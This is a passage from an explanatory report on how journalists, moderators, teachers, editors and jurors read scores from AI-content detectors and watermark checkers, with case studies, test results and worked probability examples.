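The study had 24 participants, enough to show that journalists sometimes over-rely on a detector but too few to show how often they do so at work. Sohrawardi later repeated the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the importance of the story and explicit suspicions about a video all affected how journalists used the tool. The exercises revealed both automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

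The researchers had built a detector, but they advised caution about releasing such tools until journalists better understand the limitations. Sohrawardi wants developers to describe the best and worst conditions for using a tool, including poor lighting and heavy compression. The later project also turned the role-play into a training simulation, which proved workable in a small pilot.

### Scores that fact-checkers struggle to interpret

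WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts who can analyse suspicious files. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS, draws on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with the fact-checkers and experts involved.

Fact-checkers often said they had difficulty interpreting confidence scores. Some users expect a detector to find any kind of manipulation, including edits made by hand, so they read a clean result as a guarantee that the file is unaltered. Others treat any sign of AI as a sign of deceit, although a video with an AI voiceover can be accurate.

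Low-quality files make the scores even harder to interpret. Much of what fact-checkers receive has passed through several messaging apps and social networks, each of which may compress it again. Some of the experts turned down cases because the quality was too low for a reliable result. The detectors gave inconclusive results on a recording of a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, apparently because radio speech sounds unlike their training recordings. Users can't tell from a score that there is such a mismatch unless the developer has built in a warning.

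WITNESS therefore wants tools to list the kinds of manipulation they can detect and flag files that fall outside that range. It also wants them to mark the suspicious moments or regions, add information from the metadata, and replace "real" and "fake" with more precise wording. anlen and Wojciak accept that developers should keep some details private, because forgers could use them to evade detection.

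These requests come from cases and interviews, not from tests of whether the changes improve decisions. Marking suspicious regions looks the least promising, because readers can rarely tell from a heatmap that a verdict is wrong. A warning that a file is too compressed is more useful, because a journalist can then ask the source for the original.

### A 96.9% score for a real video

During the 2026 war with Iran, false rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He responded by posting a video of himself in a café. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an investigation for the media-monitoring company NewsGuard, reports that social media users shared the clip with a result from Hive that labelled it "likely to be AI-Generated", with a probability of 96.9%. Anti-Israel and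 pro-Iran users claimed this proved that Netanyahu was dead.

Comparisons with other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. Someone seems to have applied a filter or a light edit that slightly blurred the background, which apparently led Hive to flag the clip. Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's questions about it.

A Hive score is evidence about whether AI made or changed a picture. It can't distinguish an invented café scene from a real one with a softened background, and it contains no information about whether Netanyahu was alive. If someone used AI to edit the picture, the flag was arguably correct, but the conclusion people drew from it was still false. Comparing the café with other footage was a better check because it tested whether the scene was real.

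The case illustrates what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage that the spread of deepfakes gives to people who want to deny authentic evidence. Sometimes the person in the video is the one who denies it. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a recording of his own speech as a deepfake, according to anlen and Wojciak. The experts confirmed that the recording was authentic but struggled to demonstrate this, because proving that nobody manipulated a video is harder than pointing to a manipulation. A high score from a well-known detector makes such denials more convincing, since few people who see the screenshot will know what the score measures.

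### Five tools, 45 images

In April and May 2026, NewsGuard tested how five detectors handle pictures like those circulating during the war. Blachez and colleagues chose 15 authentic images from Google Earth and news organisations such as Reuters, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered versions of each. For the light edit, they asked the tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background, much like the change that apparently led Hive to flag the Netanyahu video. For the heavy edit, they asked for a change to the picture's meaning, such as adding a missile hitting a ship.

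They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as a flag.

| Images flagged, out of 15 | Authentic | Light edit | Heavy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive's result for heavy edits is uncertain because NewsGuard reports both nine images and a rate of 73.33%, which would be eleven.

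The tools wrongly flagged authentic images in 10 of 75 checks, or 13.33%. This average doesn't describe the individual tools well, since ScamAI made six of the ten errors and Hive and Sightengine made none. But 15 images are too few to show that Hive and Sightengine rarely make this error, because a detector that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of clearing all 15.

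The light edits are the bigger problem for a reader. ScamAI flagged them more often than the heavy ones, and three other tools flagged both kinds at similar rates. Only Hive flagged heavy edits at least twice as often as light ones. With most of these tools, an editor can't tell from a flag whether someone brightened a photograph or added a missile to it.

The companies disagree about what a flag should mean. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, told NewsGuard that his company's model counts a real picture as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its basic model looks for images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited, and that more advanced models handle lighter edits. By these definitions, both tools can be right when they disagree about a lightly edited photograph. An editor who sees only "AI-generated" from one and "real" from the other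 would reasonably think that one of them had failed. However, Sightengine also missed ten of the 15 heavy edits, and its definition doesn't explain those errors.

The tools gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images. At most ten of those images were authentic, because the tools flagged authentic images only ten times in total. The other 25 or more were edited, and some of the conflicting results on these may come from different definitions of "AI-generated".

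When the tools disagree, an editor can take a majority vote. NewsGuard's totals imply that a rule of flagging any image that at least three of the five tools flag would have caught at least 11 of the 15 heavy edits and wrongly flagged at most one authentic image. It would also have flagged at least nine of the light edits. Voting therefore works fairly well for finding out whether AI was used on a picture, but the editor still has to find out what it changed.

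It is more reassuring when all the tools agree that an image is authentic. None of the heavily edited images passed all five tools, and at most one of the lightly edited ones did, compared with at least five of the authentic images. However, detectors can all miss the same fakes, as the three free classifiers did with the HeyGen avatars.

A flag in a stranger's screenshot is weaker evidence than the same flag from a detector that a newsroom chose in advance, because the stranger may have picked the detector for its result. Between six and ten of the 15 authentic images were flagged by at least one of the five detectors, so someone who wants to discredit a real photograph has a good chance of finding a detector that will flag it, and can post that result without mentioning the others.

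When detectors conflict, a better tool sometimes settles the question. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and at least one detector flagged the original. WITNESS's experts used more advanced tools and reached a firm conclusion about which image was manipulated. In another case, the experts' own tools disagreed. The teams then traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used further image analysis, and concluded that the picture was authentic. Most newsrooms don't have forensic experts to call, but they can look for other evidence, which will usually be more useful than running another detector.

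### "Made or edited" with AI

Checking for a watermark such as SynthID seems to avoid these problems. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 October in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google had opened its detector to the public. Google had first tested it with journalists. A picture in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the result for a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich: "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI."

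Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said this was wrong, and Full Fact said they appeared to be real. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected watermark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a file. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the organisation a watermark can't show whether AI generated a whole new picture or only modified an existing one. "Made or edited" is therefore more accurate than the raccoon video's "made with". But a reader who sees "made or edited" beside a photograph of a politician at an event may well conclude that the event never happened.

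A flag on a real photograph has at least two innocent explanations. The detector may have reported a watermark that wasn't there, or the file may have a genuine watermark because an aide or a photo app used AI to improve the picture without the politician knowing. In the second case, the detector would be right and the politician's denial would be sincere but mistaken. A denial proves little on its own, since someone who had posted a fake would also have a motive to deny it.

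*SNP edited image sows confusion online*, by the charity Full Fact, compares a photograph shared by John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), with agency photos from the same press call in Edinburgh. The scene was very similar, but in Swinney's version the billboard was brighter and the writing on the signs was garbled. The party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". It didn't directly say whether it had used AI. A detector might well have flagged the picture, but the agency photos could show that the press call took place and what the signs looked like.

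A watermark is most useful when the scene is in doubt. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark survived even though people had been sharing the image as a screenshot. Without the watermark, a journalist who had only the picture would have had to judge it by eye or trust a classifier's guess. The watermark alone couldn't rule out a real photograph that someone had altered, so it would still have been worth looking for an original.

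### Three answers about one photograph

Google also lets people check for its SynthID watermark by asking its chatbot, Gemini. The user then gets the detector's result through a language model, which can introduce errors. Google says in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" in its reply. The user may not be able to tell which part of the answer is based on the watermark.

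In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. In *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), The Intercept describes uploading the picture to Gemini and asking about SynthID. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, and The Intercept reported this finding in a story.

Google then told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result. When they asked Gemini again, it called the picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. On a third try, it said that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. The Intercept couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the later ones had missed a real watermark, because it had no other easy way to test for one.

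The story's main claim held up because other evidence supported it. Less than an hour before the White House post, the homeland security secretary had posted a photo of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had been there, said she hadn't cried, and the White House described its picture as a meme. But only Gemini's first answer supported the more specific claim that the picture was doctored with *Google's* AI. Running the same check twice before publication might have revealed the problem. The reporters also hadn't kept the exact wording of their first question, which Google later asked for.

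Fact-checkers at Lead Stories found a more predictable fault that summer. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reports a test with four files: a real photo, a real video, an AI-generated photo and an AI-generated video. He uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to the same chat, in both orders, and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini always repeated its first answer for the second file. An editor checking a batch of pictures could have cleared every fake because the first picture was real. Schenk recommended starting a new chat for every file. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests seemed to confirm this.

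A negative answer from Gemini needs even more care. Google's help page says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. But the same page also says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that a small edit may not carry one. Gemini also recognises only content from Google's own tools, whereas the public SynthID Detector also covers partners such as OpenAI, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Gemini could therefore find no watermark in a picture made with ChatGPT, while SynthID Detector finds one. OpenAI has its own checker, but it accepts only still images and audio, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, so journalists cannot use it to check a suspicious video.

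### Detectors as a first filter

Despite these failures, journalists have good reason to run a detector early, to decide what to check first. A detector takes seconds, while finding a witness may take hours. Sohrawardi argues that journalists could verify any piece of information from its context without such tools, but more slowly.

Using a detector to choose which pictures to check first could save a newsroom time. AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Suppose a newsroom receives 400 suspicious pictures, of which 100 are AI fakes, and uses a detector that performs as well as the average of NewsGuard's five. The detector would flag about 75 of the fakes and 40 of the 300 real pictures. Staff who checked those 115 flagged pictures first would find about 75 fakes, compared with about 29 if they checked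 115 pictures at random.

The same figures show why the filter shouldn't make the decision. Only 65% of the flags would be right, so a newsroom that rejected every flagged picture would throw away 40 real ones. Of the 285 unflagged pictures, 25 would be fake, which is far too many to publish the whole group without further checks. If a fifth of the real pictures had been lightly retouched with AI, flags on real pictures would rise from 40 to about 70, and barely half of all flags would be right.

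A filter like this also depends on suitable files. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false alarms, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these. A detector is therefore least likely to be reliable on breaking news from a war, when a newsroom most needs a quick answer. A guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) adds that a detector trained on politicians may recognise a fake Volodymyr Zelensky but fail on someone with few pictures online. One built to spot AI-generated images may also miss a face swap in a video. Before a story breaks, a newsroom should test its detector on pictures of known origin to learn which kinds of file the detector handles badly.

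Most of all, the newsroom needs another way to check what the filter picks out, and with audio it may not have one. A reverse image search can't verify a leaked phone call, and the only people who know whether the conversation took place may be those accused of taking part. anlen and Wojciak acknowledge that fact-checkers sometimes have to use detectors as their main evidence in such cases. Before Ghana's last general election, a detector wrongly flagged a recording of the country's president. The WITNESS experts using it noticed the mistake only because they had also analysed the audio themselves. A newsroom that can't get expert help in time can still hold the story, or report that it doesn't know whether the recording is genuine.

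## How moderators, teachers and editors act on a threshold

Unlike newsrooms, which can hold a story while someone looks for another source, moderators, teachers and magazine editors have too many items to check each one closely, so they often use a threshold to choose which ones get a second look. Someone else usually set that threshold, and the person who acts on it may see only a flag. Inspera's *AI Content Prediction (Pangram)*, a help page for a digital exam platform, explains that the institution's settings determine whether staff see Pangram's result as a percentage or a risk level.

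### What a toxicity score ranks

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for news sites and forums. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely readers are to see a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would call it toxic. Google has announced that the service will end after 2026, but the difference between likelihood and severity matters for any classifier that learns from readers' opinions.

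Moderators who work through a queue sorted by such a score see the most widely recognised insults first. Suppose "you're an idiot" scores 0.9, while a comment that casually mentions another user's street scores 0.4 because most readers miss the threat. Moderators would see the insult first, and if the threshold were 0.8, they would not see the threat at all. A platform that wants moderators to see the most harmful posts first needs a separate estimate of harm.

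Middling scores are also awkward because more evidence can't always resolve them. An editor can investigate a photograph that scores 50%. But if half of all readers find a joke hateful, there may be nothing more to find out, and the moderator has to decide whose reaction counts under the platform's rules.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, let people choose where to trust a classifier instead of checking its decisions one at a time. Participants wrote keyword rules that selected the comments the classifier could act on alone. The experiment included comments similar to the classifier's training data and comments that differed from it, and the results suggested that such rules can improve on the classifier's own decisions. One rule can cover thousands of posts, which suits moderation. But people need to know where the classifier is reliable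 to write a good rule, and participants in other experiments were poor at telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens to the cases above it. Let p be the probability that an essay is AI-written, A the harm of acting against an honest student and M the harm of missing a real case. Acting does more good than harm if

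p × M > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, a school should accuse a student only when the probability that the essay is AI-written is above 90%. If the school would only reread the essay, acting wrongly does little harm, and a probability of 20% may be enough. A school that uses the same threshold for both decisions will either accuse too many students or reread too few essays.

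Because a detector's score usually isn't p, vendors tend to limit the false positive rate instead and accept that they will miss some AI text. Josh Johnston, a vice-president at the detector company Turnitin, describes this trade-off in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* and says the company tests to keep false positives under 1%. Researchers often choose the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, which is a poor rule for misconduct cases. That rule ranks a threshold with 95% detection and 5% false positives (a gap of 90 points) above one with 90% detection and 1% false positives (a gap of 89), although the first flags five times as many honest students.

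Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show how much the choice matters in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran two detectors on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Applicants between 2020 and 2022 wrote their essays before ChatGPT's release or within a day of it, so flags on those essays were almost certainly false.

| What counts as a flag | Applicants flagged per year, 2020–2022 | Applicants flagged in 2025 |
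|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

The program banned all use of generative AI, so a partly AI-written essay also broke the rules. An administrator enforcing the ban strictly would have a reason to flag essays labeled "Mixed" as well, but doing so with Pangram would have flagged more than ten times as many honest applicants.

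Each applicant submitted at least five essays, and one flagged essay was enough to flag the applicant. Under the looser definition, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays in 2022 but 11.9% of applicants. A dean who heard only the essay figure would expect about a quarter as many wrongly flagged applicants as the policy would produce.

The text around an essay can affect the result. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting, the labels on 1,015 essays changed, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the assignment question, may therefore get a flag that the student's own words wouldn't have triggered.

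### What the percentages count

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the percentage as the share of "qualifying text" that AI probably generated, including AI text that someone then ran through a paraphrasing tool. Qualifying text means sentences in paragraphs of longer prose. Lists, tables, code and poetry don't count, because the model doesn't detect AI reliably in them. If a 2,000-word lab report contains 500 words of qualifying text and Turnitin flags 250 of them, the score will be 50%, although the flagged words make up an eighth of the document.

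Turnitin replaces any result from 1 to 19% with an asterisk and shows no highlights, because its tests found more false positives in that range. A teacher who sees the asterisk knows that the tool flagged some text, but can't see which text. Before July 2024, teachers could see the percentages. Hiding them prevents a teacher from treating a 7% score as proof of minor AI use, but it also means that a 3,000-word essay with 570 AI-written words (19%) can show only an asterisk.

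Pangram gives different advice about low scores. It says scores below 20% often reflect the use of standard writing aids, while scores above 60% often warrant a conversation with the writer. But if a school bans AI entirely, Pangram says even 15% probably calls for an investigation. Turnitin would give such an essay only an asterisk. Nearly all of Pangram's false flags in the admissions data came from the "Mixed" label, which is some reason for caution.

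TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student whose essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story scored 18% on a checker installed on a school laptop. The score fell to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without". We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but it illustrates why a small percentage is a weak basis for an accusation.

The meaning of Pangram's percentage has also changed. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, wrote in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* (2025) that 99% meant the company was 99% confident that AI had produced some portion of the text. A year later, the company was explaining the percentage as a share of the text. A teacher who still relied on the earlier meaning would now misread Pangram's scores.

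Programmers who use Pangram 4, released in 2026, get yet another number. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes the formula from the company's documentation:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

A score of 0.5 could mean the model assigns a high probability to a person having written the text with some AI help. It could also mean the model assigns about equal probabilities to the text being written entirely by AI and entirely by a person. A school's rules might allow the first case, but the second requires more evidence. The tool also reports high, medium or low confidence, which is not a calibrated probability, according to its documentation.

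### How teachers and admissions officers judge

In the closest experiment with working teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

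When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought AI had given it ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away. When the 5 was too generous, the source made no clear difference. Teachers generally thought less of the AI grader than of the human one, yet they corrected its overly harsh grade less.

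A false flag from a detector is also a harsh mistake, so teachers may be slower to reject one than to reject a colleague's hunch. This extrapolates from grading. It may understate the problem, because these teachers had the correct answers in front of them, and teachers have no answer key for who wrote an essay.

If a school gives up detectors, its readers will still suspect that AI wrote some essays. In the study by Isley and colleagues, five staff members at an admissions office that didn't screen essays with any tool agreed to rate up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating. Staff placed some essays on the AI side of the scale, and GPTZero classed about a third of those as human.

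Staff also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were written with AI, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing and the applicant's background. After the same adjustment, GPTZero's label made no clear difference to the rating. An honest applicant whose writing sounds like a chatbot's would probably be marked down as much as one who used a chatbot, and would never find out. Five people from one office are too few to show how common this is. But in the real admissions decisions of 2023 and 2024, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission compared with similar applicants, which is consistent with the lower ratings.

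### The dispute over Pangram

Editors face the same problem with strangers' work. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, recalls that monthly submissions had doubled by February 2023, from about 1,100 in 2021. That was more than he could handle, so he temporarily stopped accepting them. Pangram, which makes an AI text detector, grew on demand for detection. Its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

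Spero argues that readers deserve to know whether a writer bothered to write. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack has partnered with Pangram so that readers can scan posts themselves. Spero complains that people dismiss Pangram because a dozen earlier detectors were bad, and the evidence supports him. CJR notes that *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* found Pangram's error rates to be near zero on medium-length and long passages. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI ones.

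Accused writers have little evidence to offer beyond their own word. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it. The client said she chose another writer for experience and fit. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes a reader who accused him of using AI because Pangram rated one section of an old post 100% AI with high confidence. He ran the check himself and got the same result, but says no language model has written or edited anything he publishes.

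These accounts and the good test results can both be true. Pangram puts its error rate at one in 24,000 documents, and an honest writer who is wrongly flagged has a good reason to write about it. Readers who scan many passages looking for a flag are also more likely to find a false one. Suppose a columnist has published 5,000 passages and Pangram wrongly flags one human passage in 24,000. Someone who scans all 5,000 has a 19% chance of finding at least one false flag.

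Repeating the check can make things worse. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth quotes James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal*, who reran the check on three of the newspaper's opinion pieces that researchers had publicly listed as containing AI text.

| Writer | Label in the researchers' database | Taranto's result |
|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI |
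| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI |

Taranto considered these changes enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram. That goes too far, since one of the three results became more incriminating and only one cleared the writer. A newer version of the model might explain the changes. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists a new model, a new way of dividing documents over 450 words and a bug fix that altered up to 3% of predictions, all in May 2026. An editor who accuses someone should at least record the date, the version and the exact text. Blum told Taranto that he uses ChatGPT to check his grammar but doesn't paste in its output, and Spencer said he doesn't use AI at all.

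Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, though he thinks some could help editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. Rejecting without accusing protects a writer's reputation, but it also hides mistakes. An editor with hundreds of other manuscripts loses little by wrongly rejecting one, so A in the inequality above looks small to the editor. The writer loses the sale and may never learn why. McGraw now avoids certain words and leaves out some commas to try to seem human.

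### Writers whose work triggers more flags

The best-known evidence of uneven errors is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues with essays by non-native English speakers, but it is now mostly out of date. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flags none of the same 91 essays. They also warn that public tests become less reliable because a company can train on them, and zero flags on 91 essays is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. The admissions study is better evidence because its essays were private, and it found no higher false positive rate for international applicants.

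Errors still vary with the kind of writing. In Pangram's own tests, the false positive rate was 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry, or about one text in 5,000 against one in 200. The rate for academic writing put through Google Translate was 0.17%, but that was one error in 600 texts, which is too few to show that people who write in another language first are wrongly flagged more often.

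Autistic writers have often reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter, which can itself raise the chance of a flag, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the first 300 words of longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a slightly wider gap.

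That amounts to five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The detector was OpenAI's from 2019, which no school should still be using, and forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic. The result makes the complaint plausible but doesn't show how current tools treat autistic students. It also doesn't support the usual explanation that autistic writing is more predictable, since the two groups' posts were about equally predictable.

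A reader who knows only a tool's average error rate will misjudge a writer whose style triggers more false flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written essays by nine-tenths of students and 5.5% of those by the rest, so its average false positive rate is 1%. If it catches 80% of AI essays and a tenth of all essays are AI-written, a teacher who uses the average will conclude that a flag is right 90% of the time, but for a student in the smaller group it is right 62% of the time.

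A second flag on the same student is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the student's style caused a false alarm on the first essay, that style will still be there in the next. A teacher who treats the two flags as independent could become nearly certain that the student used AI when they didn't. A better check is to run the tool on work the student wrote under supervision and see whether that gets flagged too.

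HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, guidance from a British higher-education think tank, advises universities to publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with the number of essays they check. This would help, but a single rate is an average across students, and protecting every student is much harder. Garland shows that if a university allows no student more than a 1% chance of a false flag, and the student whose writing is closest to AI output differs from that output by only 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, a detector that uses only the text can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

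### When the rules allow AI editing

A detector can correctly flag AI use when no misconduct has occurred. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish the abstracts of 642 published papers, as a student might if the rules allowed help with language. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

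Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Neither tool flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, so the tools correctly detected a change, but they couldn't show whether the author's university would permit it.

Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts that it flagged only from 85% to 80%. Most of these abstracts scored too high for any moderate threshold to separate them from abstracts that the AI had written from scratch.

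Pangram flagged 2% of unedited chemistry abstracts from 2023–2025 and 27% of unedited theology abstracts from the same years. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But the tool flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the discipline's style alone doesn't seem to cause the flags. A larger share of theologians may have used AI. A dean who saw only the 27% couldn't tell whether authors had cheated, been falsely flagged or legitimately asked for help with their English.

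The detector classifies a text by who worded it, while a teacher usually wants to know who did the thinking. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that when people wrote up an AI's ideas in their own words, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human 96% of the time. A student who rewrites a chatbot's argument will therefore usually pass, while one who asks a chatbot to smooth the sentences of an original argument may face a hearing.

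Deliberate cheats may also do better than honest students. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine prose, the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. The test used Pangram 3.2, and the company says Pangram 4 catches nearly 99% of text from 13 such programs, so this way of evading detection may no longer work.

Vendors and researchers largely agree on what a teacher should do with a flag, though their advice does not come from experiments with teachers. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* calls the score a single data point, to weigh against what the teacher knows about the student. Spero recommends asking students how they wrote the essay, and Karr and colleagues recommend checking drafts and revision histories. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, adds that keystroke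 records can show the pauses and corrections of ordinary writing, which are largely missing when someone pastes or copies out a finished text. If a student used AI only to polish an essay, an earlier draft can show which ideas were already there.

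## How jurors weigh a detector's verdict with other evidence

If one side in a trial calls a recording fake and an expert reports that a detector flagged it, the jurors have to weigh the flag against phone records, witness testimony and the rest of the case. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining evidence. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared that rule with the judgements of mock jurors, who decide invented cases for research, but the evidence in those cases was mostly hair, DNA and shoeprints.

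### Combining evidence with odds

The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a detector's flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 images caught 90% of fakes and flagged 10% of real pictures, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

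odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

When 5% of the images are fake, there is one fake for every 19 real images, so the odds before the check are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 9, making them 9 to 19. That is a probability of 9/28, or 32%, which matches the answer from the counts. When half the images are fake, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

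A clean result multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by the share of fakes that pass divided by the share of real pictures that pass. Here that ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or 1/9, so odds of 1 to 19 fall to 1 to 171.

The odds form of Bayes' rule separates the expert's job from the jurors'. Someone who has tested the detector can supply its likelihood ratio without any opinion about the case, while the starting odds come from the rest of the evidence. Suppose a man on trial for leaving a threatening voicemail says someone cloned his voice. A juror initially thinks this is as likely as not, so the odds of a fake are 1 to 1. A detector with a ratio of 9 flags the recording, but phone records show a call of the right length from his number, which the juror considers 20 times more probable if the message is genuine. The odds of a fake are then 1 × 9 × 1/20, or 9 to 20, a probability of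 31%. Nobody could measure the 20, so jurors would have to estimate it roughly.

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each new ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. A second detector trained on similar recordings may make the same mistakes as the first. If the two always agree, the second flag has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing, but a juror who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 81 instead of 9.

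### The prosecutor's fallacy and its mirror image

In 1987 William Thompson and Edward Schumann gave 144 students a description of a robbery by a man in a ski mask and the arrest of a suspect nearby. The students estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty, then learned that his hair matched hair from the mask and that 2% of people would match. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if he were innocent. The other half read that in a city of a million people, about 20,000 would match.

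Some students subtracted the 2% from 100% and concluded that the suspect was 98% likely to be guilty. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Others made the opposite error, the defense attorney's fallacy, and reasoned that a match shared with thousands of people proves nothing.

| Wording | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defense attorney's fallacy |
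|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a match if innocent | 22% | 8% |
| 2% of people, or 20,000 in the city | 4% | 17% |

The drop in the first column is too large to be chance, but the rise in the second could be, since it amounts to 12 students instead of six. Thompson and Schumann counted only students who answered exactly 98%, or who didn't change their estimate at all, so they would have missed anyone who made a milder version of either mistake.

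The match has a likelihood ratio of about 50, because a guilty man's hair would almost certainly match and an innocent man's would match one time in 50. The answer of 98% is correct for someone who starts at even odds. A student who had put the chance of guilt at 25% should have moved to 94%, which is close to 98%. The fallacy causes the largest errors when there is little other evidence. If the suspect were one of 1,000 equally likely men, for example, the match would raise the probability of his guilt only to about 5%.

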